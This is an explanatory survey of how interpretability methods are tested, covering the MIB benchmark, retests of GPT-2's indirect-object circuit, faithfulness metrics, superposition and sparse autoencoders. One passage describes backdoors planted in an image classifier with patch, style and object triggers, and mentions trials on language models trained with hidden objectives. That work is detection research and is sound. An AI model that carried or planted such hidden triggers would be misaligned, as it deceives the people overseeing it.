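*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing methods on the same data. It has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for locating the variables of a proposed algorithm. The shared tasks are the indirect-object task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The benchmark uses four language models, from GPT-2 Small with 117 million parameters to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion.

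In the circuit track, a method ranks a model's connections by importance. The benchmark then builds circuits of different sizes from the top of the ranking and replaces all other activations with ones from a contrasting prompt. With m for the right answer's lead in logits over the contrasting prompt's answer, the faithfulness of circuit C in network N is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where ∅ is the network with every component ablated. If the whole network's lead is 4, the fully ablated network's is −4 and the circuit's is 2, then f is 6/8, or 0.75. One score, the performance ratio, is the average of f over all sizes. It rewards circuits that do the task well, including those that do it better than the network. The other score, the distance, is the average gap between f and 1, so it rewards circuits that behave like the network.

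Only one model in the benchmark has a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues trained it in the style of InterpBench to do the indirect-object task. The table compares AUROC on this model with the distance score for the same task on two ordinary models.

| Method | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2: distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5: distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
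| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with contrasting prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Same, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Same, integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across the ordinary models, but on the known circuit it did no better than information flow routes, which uses no interventions and whose circuits reproduced the ordinary models' behaviour poorly. Exact patching did best on GPT-2 but worse than the random ranking on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it was run on too few examples because it is so slow, and that it shares the weakness of other methods that score connections one at a time. One small model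 is too little evidence to rank the methods, but the table gives no reason to assume that the method whose circuits best imitate a network is also best at finding the connections the network uses.

The variable track has no known answers. Mueller and colleagues propose an algorithm for each task, and a method has to find activations that behave like one of the algorithm's variables. For addition, the variable is the carried digit. If a researcher patches the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero, into a model adding 17 and 25, the output should change from 42 to 32. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the best layer for distributed alignment search and for a control that patches the whole activation vector. The city questions come from an older dataset about countries, continents and languages.

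| Proposed variable | Distributed alignment search | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of the right answer (multiple choice and science) | 94–100% | 99–100% |
| Position of the right answer (same tasks) | 84–100% | 68–99% |
| Country, continent or language of a city | 64–85% | 53–62% |
| Carried one, Llama-3.1 | 65% | 45% |
| Carried one, Gemma-2 | 35% | 35% |

The near-perfect scores for the answer's letter are weak evidence, because patching everything works just as well. The results for the answer's position are better evidence. For the carried 1, Mueller and colleagues consider the Gemma result no better than chance and the Llama result only a faint sign of success. The models may not carry at all, or they may store the carry in a form that these methods cannot find. The benchmark cannot show whether the hypothesis is false or the method failed, but a test on a model with a planted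 carry could. The variables in the indirect-object task, the position and identity of the repeated name, are also hypotheses, taken from a published analysis of GPT-2.

The same track compared sparse autoencoders with plain neurons (the individual numbers in an activation vector). A training procedure selected the autoencoder features or neurons that best matched each variable. Averaged over layers, neurons did better in all 16 comparisons, by 1 to 14 percentage points. In the best layer, autoencoder features did better in three comparisons, each time by one point. Distributed alignment search beat both overall, as expected, because it learns its directions from the proposed algorithm. The result is evidence against the idea that autoencoders automatically isolate the variables researchers care about, though their features may still help find variables that nobody has thought of.

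*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the benchmark. One team averaged the rankings from four methods and scored a performance ratio of 2.43 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2, against 1.85 for integrated gradients over inputs. Such circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the whole network does, presumably because they leave out parts that work against it, so they describe the network poorly. Another team discarded connections that helped in some samples of the data and harmed in others. It had some of the best distance scores, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama its distance was 0.45, against 0.09 for the best earlier method. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner and list no score for any new entry on the model with the known circuit.

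In the variable track, maps with a non-linear step raised the average score for a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%, but the only such map tried on the carried 1 did not improve the score. Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear maps may learn a variable the model does not contain, as Sutter's team had shown, and ask for more controls.

Rankings of the methods also depend on how the benchmark ablates the rest of the network. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that a different choice of ablation can reverse the order, and their software reports several checks instead of one score. Mueller and colleagues scored circuits using contrasting prompts, and they acknowledge that some of the leading methods find circuits in a similar way. Their benchmark is good evidence that, by this standard,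 these methods find much better circuits than chance would.

### Backdoors planted in image networks

Another kind of trial tests whether a tool helps people find something they were not told about. A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger appears in its input. Stephen Casper and colleagues planted twelve backdoors in an image classifier for *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). Some triggers were small patches pasted onto the image, others were styles applied to all of it, and the rest were ordinary objects in the scene.

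The team first tried 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image most relevant to the network's decision. These tools often failed to pick out the trigger, even in images that contained it. Seven other tools generated images from the network itself, without examples of the trigger, and people then tried to recognise the trigger in those images. Some tools helped, but none was reliable. This test was stricter than a benchmark score, because a tool passed only if a person could learn something true from it. It was easy in one respect, because each backdoor tied a single trigger to a single wrong answer.

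A public competition followed in 2024. Its organisers featured four entries and reported a new record on the benchmark, but they concluded that it was still difficult to help people diagnose trojans reliably. Researchers have since run similar trials on language models trained with a hidden objective.

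## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 and its retests

An ordinary language model has no design to check an explanation against, but several teams can test the same explanation in different ways. Teams have done this most thoroughly for GPT-2 Small's ability to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe the circuit for this indirect-object task as the most studied in any language model.

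### The task and the 26 heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random first names, places and objects. Every prompt introduces two people, then repeats the name of one of them (the subject), who gives or says something to the other (the indirect object). The model should continue with the indirect object's name. GPT-2 Small gave this name a higher logit than the subject's name in 99.3% of 100,000 prompts, and the logit difference averaged 3.56.

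This is a lenient measure of success because it compares only the two names and leaves out every other word. On average, the model gave the right name a probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. A stricter measure or different prompts could explain the difference.

A simple algorithm would solve the task: find all the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this algorithm. Each of the 26 belongs to the circuit only at a particular position in the sentence.

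| Type of head | Number | Position | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Word after the first "John" | Record that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal where it is |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Final "to" | Pick up the signal and turn later heads' attention away from "John" |
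| Name mover | 3 | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Final "to" | Take over if researchers ablate the name movers |

The negative name movers lower the probability the model assigns to the right answer. The team speculates that they make the model less confident, which would reduce its training loss when it is wrong.

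### How path patching established the links

Activation patching changes a head's output for every later part of the network. If the answer changes, the head may have affected it directly or by way of other heads. Wang's team introduced path patching to separate these routes. A test of the link from one head to a later component has four steps:

1. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt and on one with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Lucy gave a drink to", and saves the activations from both.
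2. The researcher runs the original prompt again with every head fixed at its original activation, except the head under test, which gets its activation from the three-name prompt. The MLP layers recompute their outputs.
3. The researcher records the input that the later component would receive in this run.
4. The researcher runs the original prompt once more with the recorded input in place, lets everything after that component respond, and measures the right name's lead.

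The three-name prompt has the same grammar but no repeated name, so it lacks the information the task requires. The other heads stay fixed in the second step, so the head under test can influence the later component only directly or through MLP layers.

The team worked backwards from the output. Only a few heads in the last layers had a strong direct effect on the logits. Patching three of them, the name movers, reduced the right name's lead, while patching the two negative name movers increased it. To check that the name movers copy names, the team took the residual stream at a name just after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by each head's OV matrix and converted the result into logits. The name's logit was among the five highest in over 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with under 20% for an average head. This check is close to the calculation from the weights that level 6 of the scale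 requires, but covers only the last step of the algorithm.

The team next looked for what directs the name movers to "Mary". A head's query is the vector that helps determine where it attends from its current position. Path patching identified four S-inhibition heads that affect the name movers' queries, and patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John". These heads seemed to pass on two signals, one about which name occurs twice and one about where it first occurs. The team separated the signals by replacing the four heads' outputs with their outputs from altered prompts. The table shows the right name's average lead.

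| Name signal | Correct position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From a random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The lead is approximately 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 for a correct position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for the three name signals. The team fitted this formula to the same six results, so its accuracy is not separate evidence. The sign change does support the proposed algorithm. With both signals reversed, the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it normally favours "Mary", as the algorithm predicts. The evidence for this step reaches level 5.

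Tracing the circuit further back, the team found that the duplicate-token and induction heads supply most of the position signal. Replacing these heads' outputs with ones that carried an altered position signal caused a drop at least 88% as large as the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position caused a drop less than 8% as large.

The account is weaker near the start of the network, and its gaps make it a mechanism sketch. Induction heads usually help a model continue a repeated sequence, but here their output serves as a position signal, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate how. For lack of time, they also did not check the weights to see whether the duplicate-token heads really detect repeated words. They do not understand why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. They also left the MLP layers intact when they tested the circuit,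 although the model cannot do the task when all the MLP layers after the first are removed.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, the team replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over three-name prompts. The right name's lead fell from 3.56 to 3.10, which is 87% of its original value.

A high score of this kind doesn't show that the circuit includes everything the model can use. When the team ablated all three name movers, the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The team added the eight most influential of these to the circuit as backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two attended mainly to "John". After the ablation, one of the negative name movers began to favour the right name. Wang and colleagues suggest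 that the model learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this.

Because of this self-repair, ablating a part may leave the output unchanged even if the part contributes in the intact network, so the level 3 test can wrongly reject it. Path patching to the logits avoids the problem because the later heads stay fixed and cannot compensate.

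The team tests whether the circuit is complete by removing the same set of heads from the circuit and from the whole network. If the circuit is complete, the two should still perform similarly, whichever of the circuit's heads are removed. If a network contains two copies of a mechanism and the circuit includes only one, removing that copy ruins the circuit, but the network still works. The circuit's 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, so the team tried random sets, whole types of heads, and sets built up one head at a time to make the discrepancy as large as possible. Random sets and whole types of heads produced only small discrepancies, but the sets built up one head at a time produced one of 3.09, which is 87% of the model's normal lead. These sets mixed several types of heads, and the team could not interpret most of them.

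The minimality test checks whether each head is needed. Researchers can remove some other heads first, since a backup head matters only when the heads it replaces are missing. Removing each head then made a difference of at least 1% of the model's lead, which is a low threshold.

A simpler circuit shows why faithfulness alone is not enough. It had 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, and its lead was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. But it failed the completeness test even on random sets of heads and on whole types of heads. Both circuits did badly on the sets built to expose discrepancies.

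If the model relies on repetition, as the team's explanation holds, repeating both names should cause more errors. To test this, the team added a sentence about Mary between the one that introduces the two people and the one in which John gives her something. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, it did so 0.4% of the time. The prediction was correct, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of such examples without the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" in these passages, which the circuit they describe does not explain.

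### How scores depend on the ablation

The 87% is the circuit's lead divided by the whole model's. Later studies usually use F, the faithfulness score in the benchmark by Mueller's team. F subtracts the fully ablated model's lead from both numbers before dividing. If the average lead is 2.8 for the circuit, 3.5 for the whole model and 0 for the fully ablated model, F is 0.8. If a milder ablation leaves the fully ablated model with a lead of 1 and the circuit's lead stays at 2.8, F falls to 1.8/2.5, or 0.72.

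In practice, the circuit's own lead also changes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested Wang's 26 heads with three kinds of replacement for the heads outside the circuit. With averages over three-name prompts, F was 0.956, so the circuit appeared almost complete. F was 0.906 with constants chosen to keep the output close to the model's, and 0.644 with activations from a single three-name prompt, which left the circuit missing about a third of the effect by that measure.

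Miller and colleagues list six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit:

- how finely to divide the network, for instance into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections or entire paths from input to output
- what to put in place of the original activations
- whether to ablate at all token positions or only at some
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one
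- whether to ablate the circuit or everything else

A comparison of seven earlier studies found that no two had made the same choices about how to test a circuit. Wang's team, for example, described its circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads, which lets the remaining heads exchange information through connections outside the circuit. The result also depends on the values that replace the ablated activations. Averages over three-name prompts remove the identity of a name but preserve the information that a name is there, so a circuit can pass the test without containing the parts that recognise names. Setting activations to zero removes both kinds of information.

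Miller and colleagues found that small, apparently reasonable changes in method often altered faithfulness scores considerably, for this circuit and two others. They conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit, and that the ablation partly determines the task a circuit has to perform. A claim that a circuit is "87% faithful" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the ablation.

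Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a stricter test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. The researcher states which properties of the input each component's output depends on, then replaces each component's activation with one from a random prompt that has the same properties but may differ in every other way. If the statement is correct, the model should perform as well as before. For example, if the S-inhibition heads pass on only the repeated name and its position, their outputs from another sentence with the same name repeated in the same place should work equally well, even if that sentence is about a different object. An ordinary faithfulness test can't detect a mistake in such a claim, because it leaves the activations inside the circuit unchanged. Causal scrubbing treats each path through the network separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller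 and colleagues call this kind of testing often intractable and left it out of their experiments.

### Statistical tests on six circuits

A faithfulness score also needs a comparison, because a large enough random selection of connections may score well too. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied statistical tests to six circuits. Two came from programs compiled into transformers with Tracr, so their workings were known. Researchers had found the other four by hand in trained models.

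Shi and colleagues define three strict tests. A circuit passes the equivalence test if, on a random prompt, it is about as likely to outperform the whole model as to do worse. It passes the independence test if removing it leaves a model whose performance on a prompt is statistically unrelated to the whole model's. For the minimality test, they add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing a connection from one of them. Removing any one of the circuit's own connections should have a larger effect.

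| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing code documentation, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year, GPT-2 Small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The known circuits pass the tests, which is some reason to trust the tests. But a pass means only that the data showed no clear evidence of a fault, and the team did not measure how often faulty circuits pass the equivalence and independence tests. Failures are more informative, although the standard is high. A circuit fails the equivalence test if its lead is smaller than the model's on most prompts, however small the difference.

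The circuits did better in comparisons with random circuits. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. Ablating it also did more damage than ablating random circuits of the same size, wherever in the model these came from, so Wang's team had clearly found something specific. However, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the circuit's connections without making it less faithful. This is compatible with the earlier minimality result, which concerned whole heads and allowed other heads to be removed first.

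Ablating the indirect-object circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model when activations were replaced with ones from altered prompts, but not when they were set to zero. This result casts doubt on ablation as a test of a circuit's importance. Researchers who want to show that a network fails without a circuit, as level 4 requires, should therefore try more than one kind of ablation.

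### Circuits for different versions of the task

All of Wang's prompts follow similar templates, so a circuit that fits them may not fit other sentences that pose the same problem. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote seven versions of the task. Some changed the order of the names, while others had three people, an extra sentence, a passive verb or labels such as "Person X" instead of names. For each version, they searched for a new circuit with attribution patching and integrated gradients, keeping the top 5% of connections. They then ran each circuit on another version and compared its F with the F of the circuit found for that version.

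In GPT-2 Small, the team compared seven pairs of versions, testing each version's circuit on the other version. In six pairs, only one of the two circuits worked about as well on the other version as that version's own circuit. In the remaining pair, names and labels, neither did.

| Circuit found on | F on prompts with names | F on prompts with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Labels | 0.60 | 0.83 |

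The two circuits shared 30% of their combined connections. For comparison, circuits found from two halves of the same data share about 58%, and random selections of this size share about 3%. The result does not depend on the gradient estimates, because the circuits also failed to transfer in either direction when the team patched each connection exactly. Switching from names to labels produced the same result in Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5.

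The one-way failures are weaker evidence for separate mechanisms. On prompts with a passive verb, the circuit found on those prompts scored 0.52, but a circuit found on ordinary prompts that mention the subject first scored 0.85, so the search had evidently missed a much better circuit. A circuit may therefore do badly on a new version because the model uses a different mechanism there or because the original search was poor.

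Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit with a high F can combine more than one mechanism. They mixed indirect-object prompts with prompts that ask GPT-2 to continue a repeated sequence, and the search returned one circuit that scored 0.63 on both tasks. The circuit for repeated sequences alone scored −0.47 on the indirect-object task, worse than the fully ablated model. The mixed circuit combined two sets of parts, with 39% of its connections shared only with the indirect-object circuit, 32% only with the repeated-sequence circuit, and 27% with both.

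### Whether the circuits reproduce the model's mistakes

F compares averages, so it can be high even if a circuit and the model give different answers on some prompts. Suppose a model is right on 99 prompts, with a lead of 3.6 on each, and wrong on one, with a lead of −0.5. Its average lead is 3.56. If a circuit has a lead of 3.4 on all 100 prompts and the fully ablated model has a lead of zero, F is about 0.96. Yet the circuit gives the right answer on the prompt the model gets wrong, so it cannot explain that mistake.

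Zhang and colleagues tested how often this happens. GPT-2 Small ranked the wrong name higher on 884 of 100,000 indirect-object prompts. The team ran each circuit on those 884 prompts and on 10,000 that the model had answered correctly, and counted how often the circuit and the model chose the same name. They tested Wang's circuit and circuits from three automatic methods: ACDC, attribution patching with integrated gradients, and edge pruning, which learns which connections to cut. The goal of all three methods was to match the model's full output distribution, whether its answer was right or wrong. In the table, "averages" and "single prompt" refer to the replacement activations.

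| Circuit | F, averages | Correct answers matched | Errors matched | F, single prompt | Correct answers matched | Errors matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 0.887 | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| Attribution patching | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 0.905 | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 1.002 | 93.7% | 17.6% |

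Because there are only two names to choose from, random guessing would match half of the model's errors. Wang's circuit matched 15.2% with averages, so it gives the right answer on most of the prompts the model gets wrong. It has evidently kept the parts that solve the task and lost some of the influences that cause the model's errors.

With activations from a single prompt, Wang's circuit matched 40.6% of the errors, but it also began to disagree with the model on nearly 9% of the prompts that the model gets right. This is not a clear improvement, because a circuit that makes more mistakes of every kind will match more of the model's mistakes by chance. With the learned constants, the four circuits matched between 8.1% and 44.0% of the errors.

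One explanation for the low figures is that errors are rare. They made up only about 1% of the prompts that the automatic methods learned from, so a method could ignore them with almost no effect on its score. Zhang and colleagues tried giving errors half of the total weight in ACDC's search. On average, this raised the share of errors that the circuits matched from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered the share of correct answers they matched from 98.7% to 91.0%. Rarity is not the whole explanation, because a circuit can match errors less well even when they are common. The language model Gemma-2 gets 38.4% of a set of hard science questions wrong, and a circuit with 1% of the model's connections matched 80.3% of its correct answers but only 54.4% of its errors.

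Another possibility is that the errors are close calls, in which the model prefers the wrong name by so small a margin that a slight inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse the choice. To check this, the team paired 805 of the 884 errors with correct answers that the model had given by the same margin, to within 0.1 logits. Among these pairs, Wang's circuit, tested with averaged replacement activations, matched 94.9% of the correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. The gap shrank only from 84 to 80 percentage points, so close calls explain very little of it. They explain more when the replacement activations come from a single prompt, where the gap fell from 50 points to 31.

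The same check gave a different result on other tasks. For Llama-3.1 on the hard science questions, one circuit matched 80.0% of all correct answers and 54.9% of errors, but only 46.7% of correct answers with small margins. Its lower match rate on errors was therefore due to difficulty with close decisions. The tested circuits commonly missed errors, but one for completing code documentation matched errors slightly more often than correct answers, 69.4% against 65.6%.

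### What the circuit left out

Zhang and colleagues then searched for the missing influences in the heads that Wang's circuit omits. From 3,574 head-position pairs, they chose 63 that made the circuit reproduce more errors without losing many correct answers. On 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors, the extended circuit matched 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%. Agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%.

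The team selected the additions to reproduce errors, so it needed controls. Random extensions of the same structure matched between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors. Adding a constant to the subject's logit, large enough to lose the same number of correct answers, raised the share of errors matched to 20.4%. The selected heads therefore contain information about which prompts the model gets wrong. The improvement persisted with activations from a single prompt: the extended circuit matched 60.9% of the errors instead of 40.9% and agreed with more of the correct answers than before. However, on another fresh sample of 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 points, exceeding the half-point limit the team had set.

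The 63 additions more than triple the size of the circuit, which makes it harder to understand. Whether they belong in the explanation depends on what it is supposed to explain. Wang's team asked how GPT-2 finds the indirect object, and influences that only cause mistakes are arguably irrelevant to that question. But someone who wants to know when the model will fail, or why it gave a particular answer, needs to include those influences.

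The team traced how the restored heads act in the 137 additional errors that the extended circuit reproduced. In one prompt, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital, and the text ends with "Courtney gave a bone to". The model continues with "Courtney" instead of "Sara". Information about the object (the bone) changes what the S-inhibition heads pass on, and the name movers then attend more to the subject. When the team patched the altered signal from the S-inhibition heads into the original circuit, that circuit made the model's mistake on 120 of the 137 prompts. Replacing the information that the restored heads had read from the object with information from the word "snack" corrected the answer on 107 prompts. When the team repeated this test with the S-inhibition heads' outputs held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. This means that much of the object's influence passes through the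 S-inhibition heads.

In Wang's account, the S-inhibition heads pass on the repeated name and its position. That information is enough for the average prompt, but on these prompts the heads' output also depends on the object. Causal scrubbing could have exposed this omission because it would have swapped the heads' outputs between sentences about different objects. Zhang and colleagues do not know which property of the object matters.

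A second influence begins in the first layer, where five of the restored heads alter the representation of the right name. The name movers then retrieve that name less strongly, and the negative name movers retrieve it more strongly. Patching this change alone into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while the same patch at other positions in the sentence reproduced none. Even with all 63 additions, the extended circuit gives the right answer on 56 of the 225 prompts that the model gets wrong, and nobody has traced the cause of those errors.

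## Whether neurons and learned features are real parts

The indirect-object circuit consists of attention heads, which engineers define as separate units when they design a transformer. Researchers disagree about which parts an explanation of an MLP layer should use. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but much of the field turned away from them after 2020 because single neurons seemed to serve several unrelated functions, and began training additional networks to find features instead. To count as real parts, both neurons and features have to meet Craver's criteria, which include stability, independent detection and manipulation.

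### The cat-and-car neuron and superposition

*Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, examined InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve circuit. One neuron in a late layer, 4e:55, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Its firing alone doesn't show which of the two is in the picture, so an explanation of any circuit that includes it has the same ambiguity. The paper also described a car neuron connected to several neurons in the next layer, most of which seemed to detect dogs. It suggested that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons because it had too few neurons to give every feature its own. Under this idea, called the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions.

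*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and others, showed that training can produce this arrangement in very small networks. For example, two neurons can store five features as directions spaced 72° apart. To read a feature back, the network measures how far the stored vector points in that feature's direction. If only the first feature is present, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and replacing negative numbers with zero leaves only the first feature. But if the first and third features are both present, the readings are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5, and the same step leaves only the second feature, which isn't in the input. Superposition therefore works only if the features rarely occur together, as is true of most topics in text.

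The toy networks are what Craver calls a how-possibly model, and they don't show that large networks store features this way. Some direct evidence comes from language models. Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported in 2023 that neurons in early layers each respond to many unrelated two-word phrases, while several neurons together can pick out one phrase, such as "social security".

*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains that a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. If two neurons store one feature as the activations (1, 1) and another as (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features. Superposition does imply polysemantic neurons, because a layer with more features than neurons must use some neurons for more than one feature.

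### Scoring a neuron's description

In 2023 a team at OpenAI that included Cammarata tried to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, with the help of the language model GPT-4. The procedure had three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives passages with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description of what makes the neuron fire.
2. GPT-4 receives only the description and new passages, and predicts the activation on each token.
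3. The researchers compare the predictions with the real activations. The score is close to the correlation between the two.

GPT-4's descriptions captured over half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. That threshold corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7 between predicted and actual activation, since 0.7 squared is roughly one half. A low score can mean that the neuron has several functions, but GPT-4 may also have missed a single function, or identified it but could not predict how strongly the neuron would fire.

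A high score is also limited evidence, because it concerns only what makes a neuron fire. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Jing Huang and colleagues proposed two stricter tests. The first checks whether the neuron fires on all the text that fits its description and on no other text. In the second, researchers copy the neuron's activation from one prompt into another and check whether the output changes as the description predicts. For example, if a neuron is described as representing years, copying its activation from a prompt about 1915 into one about 1980 should affect what the model writes about the date. Huang's team applied both tests to the descriptions that OpenAI's method had rated most highly. Even these had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described. The lack of a clear causal effect doesn't prove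 that the descriptions were wrong, since several neurons may perform a function together and one alone may be too weak to change the output.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer does store features in superposition, researchers need to recover the directions before they can study them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder to do this for a one-layer transformer. The autoencoder converts the layer's activations x into a long list of feature activations f, most of them zero, and then tries to reconstruct x from the list:

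f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises the total activation of the features, with λ setting the balance. Few features should therefore be active on any one input, but the loss doesn't measure how the network uses them. This method finds the network's parts only if the directions that minimise the loss are also the ones the network uses.

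Early results for features were encouraging. A human rater scored features and neurons on a scale up to 14 for how well they fitted an interpretation. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. Features also affected the model's output. When Bricken and colleagues raised the activation of a feature for Arabic script, the model produced Arabic. The following year, Adly Templeton and colleagues reported similar results for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's venue for interpretability research. When they fixed the activation of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its normal maximum, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge.

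These features pass Craver's test of manipulation, at level 3 of the scale. But strongly changing activations along a direction can change the output even if the network doesn't normally use that direction, as in Makelov's copying network. An activation ten times its normal maximum is also far from the conditions in which the behaviour naturally occurs. How well features work for steering and detection therefore doesn't show whether they are the network's own parts.

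A more serious problem is that the features change with the number the researcher allows the autoencoder to use. One autoencoder by Bricken and colleagues had a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger autoencoder for the same layer split it into three. Patrick Leask and colleagues showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that larger autoencoders do more than divide the same features more finely. When they moved features from a large autoencoder into a small one, some improved the reconstruction, so the small one had missed some information entirely. They also trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first and found that many features could be broken down further. A feature for Einstein, for example, consisted of parts for scientists, Germany and famous people.

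The loss may be responsible for some of these combined features. Suppose a network represents "red" and "triangle" as two directions at right angles, u and v, and both have an activation of 1 on a red triangle. An autoencoder with one feature for each has a penalty of 2λ. A single feature for red triangles, in the direction (u + v)/√2, reconstructs the input equally well with an activation of √2, and the penalty is only 1.41λ. An autoencoder with spare features can therefore reduce its loss by adding one for red triangles, even if the original network doesn't represent them as a separate category.

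### Untrained networks as a control

Researchers can find out what a method contributes by itself by applying it to a null model, a comparison case with no mechanism to find. Julius Adebayo and colleagues argued for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed the networks' ability to classify. Some popular methods for highlighting important pixels still produced almost the same maps. Those methods were mainly picking out edges in the picture, and the maps had looked convincing because edges often outline the object.

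Thomas Heap and colleagues applied a similar check to sparse autoencoders in a 2025 paper (revised January 2026). They trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models and of copies with random weights. Automated descriptions of the features scored similarly for the two sets of models, and common measures of autoencoder quality were also similar.

This may happen for the same reason that a probe can succeed on an untrained head. Random layers scramble the embedding of "Colorado" without erasing it, so an autoencoder can find a direction for the word and GPT-4 can describe that direction accurately, even though the network has learned nothing about Colorado. Heap and colleagues suggest that text itself may already have the structure of superposition, which random networks preserve, or that random networks may add some superposition themselves.

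The revised paper says that some features from trained networks clearly come from learned computation, so the result doesn't mean that they are all artefacts. But an average score can't show which ones or how many. A claim that most neurons have clear descriptions also needs a comparison with an untrained network.

### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers who use autoencoders for circuits also make the practical argument that a circuit should need fewer features than neurons if each feature has one job. Arora, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) by tracing circuits through individual activations inside MLP layers. With the same number of parts, their neuron circuits performed as well as circuits made of autoencoder features. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or a plural verb. These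 results are consistent with the benchmark by Mueller's team, in which neurons matched proposed variables better on average than autoencoder features did.

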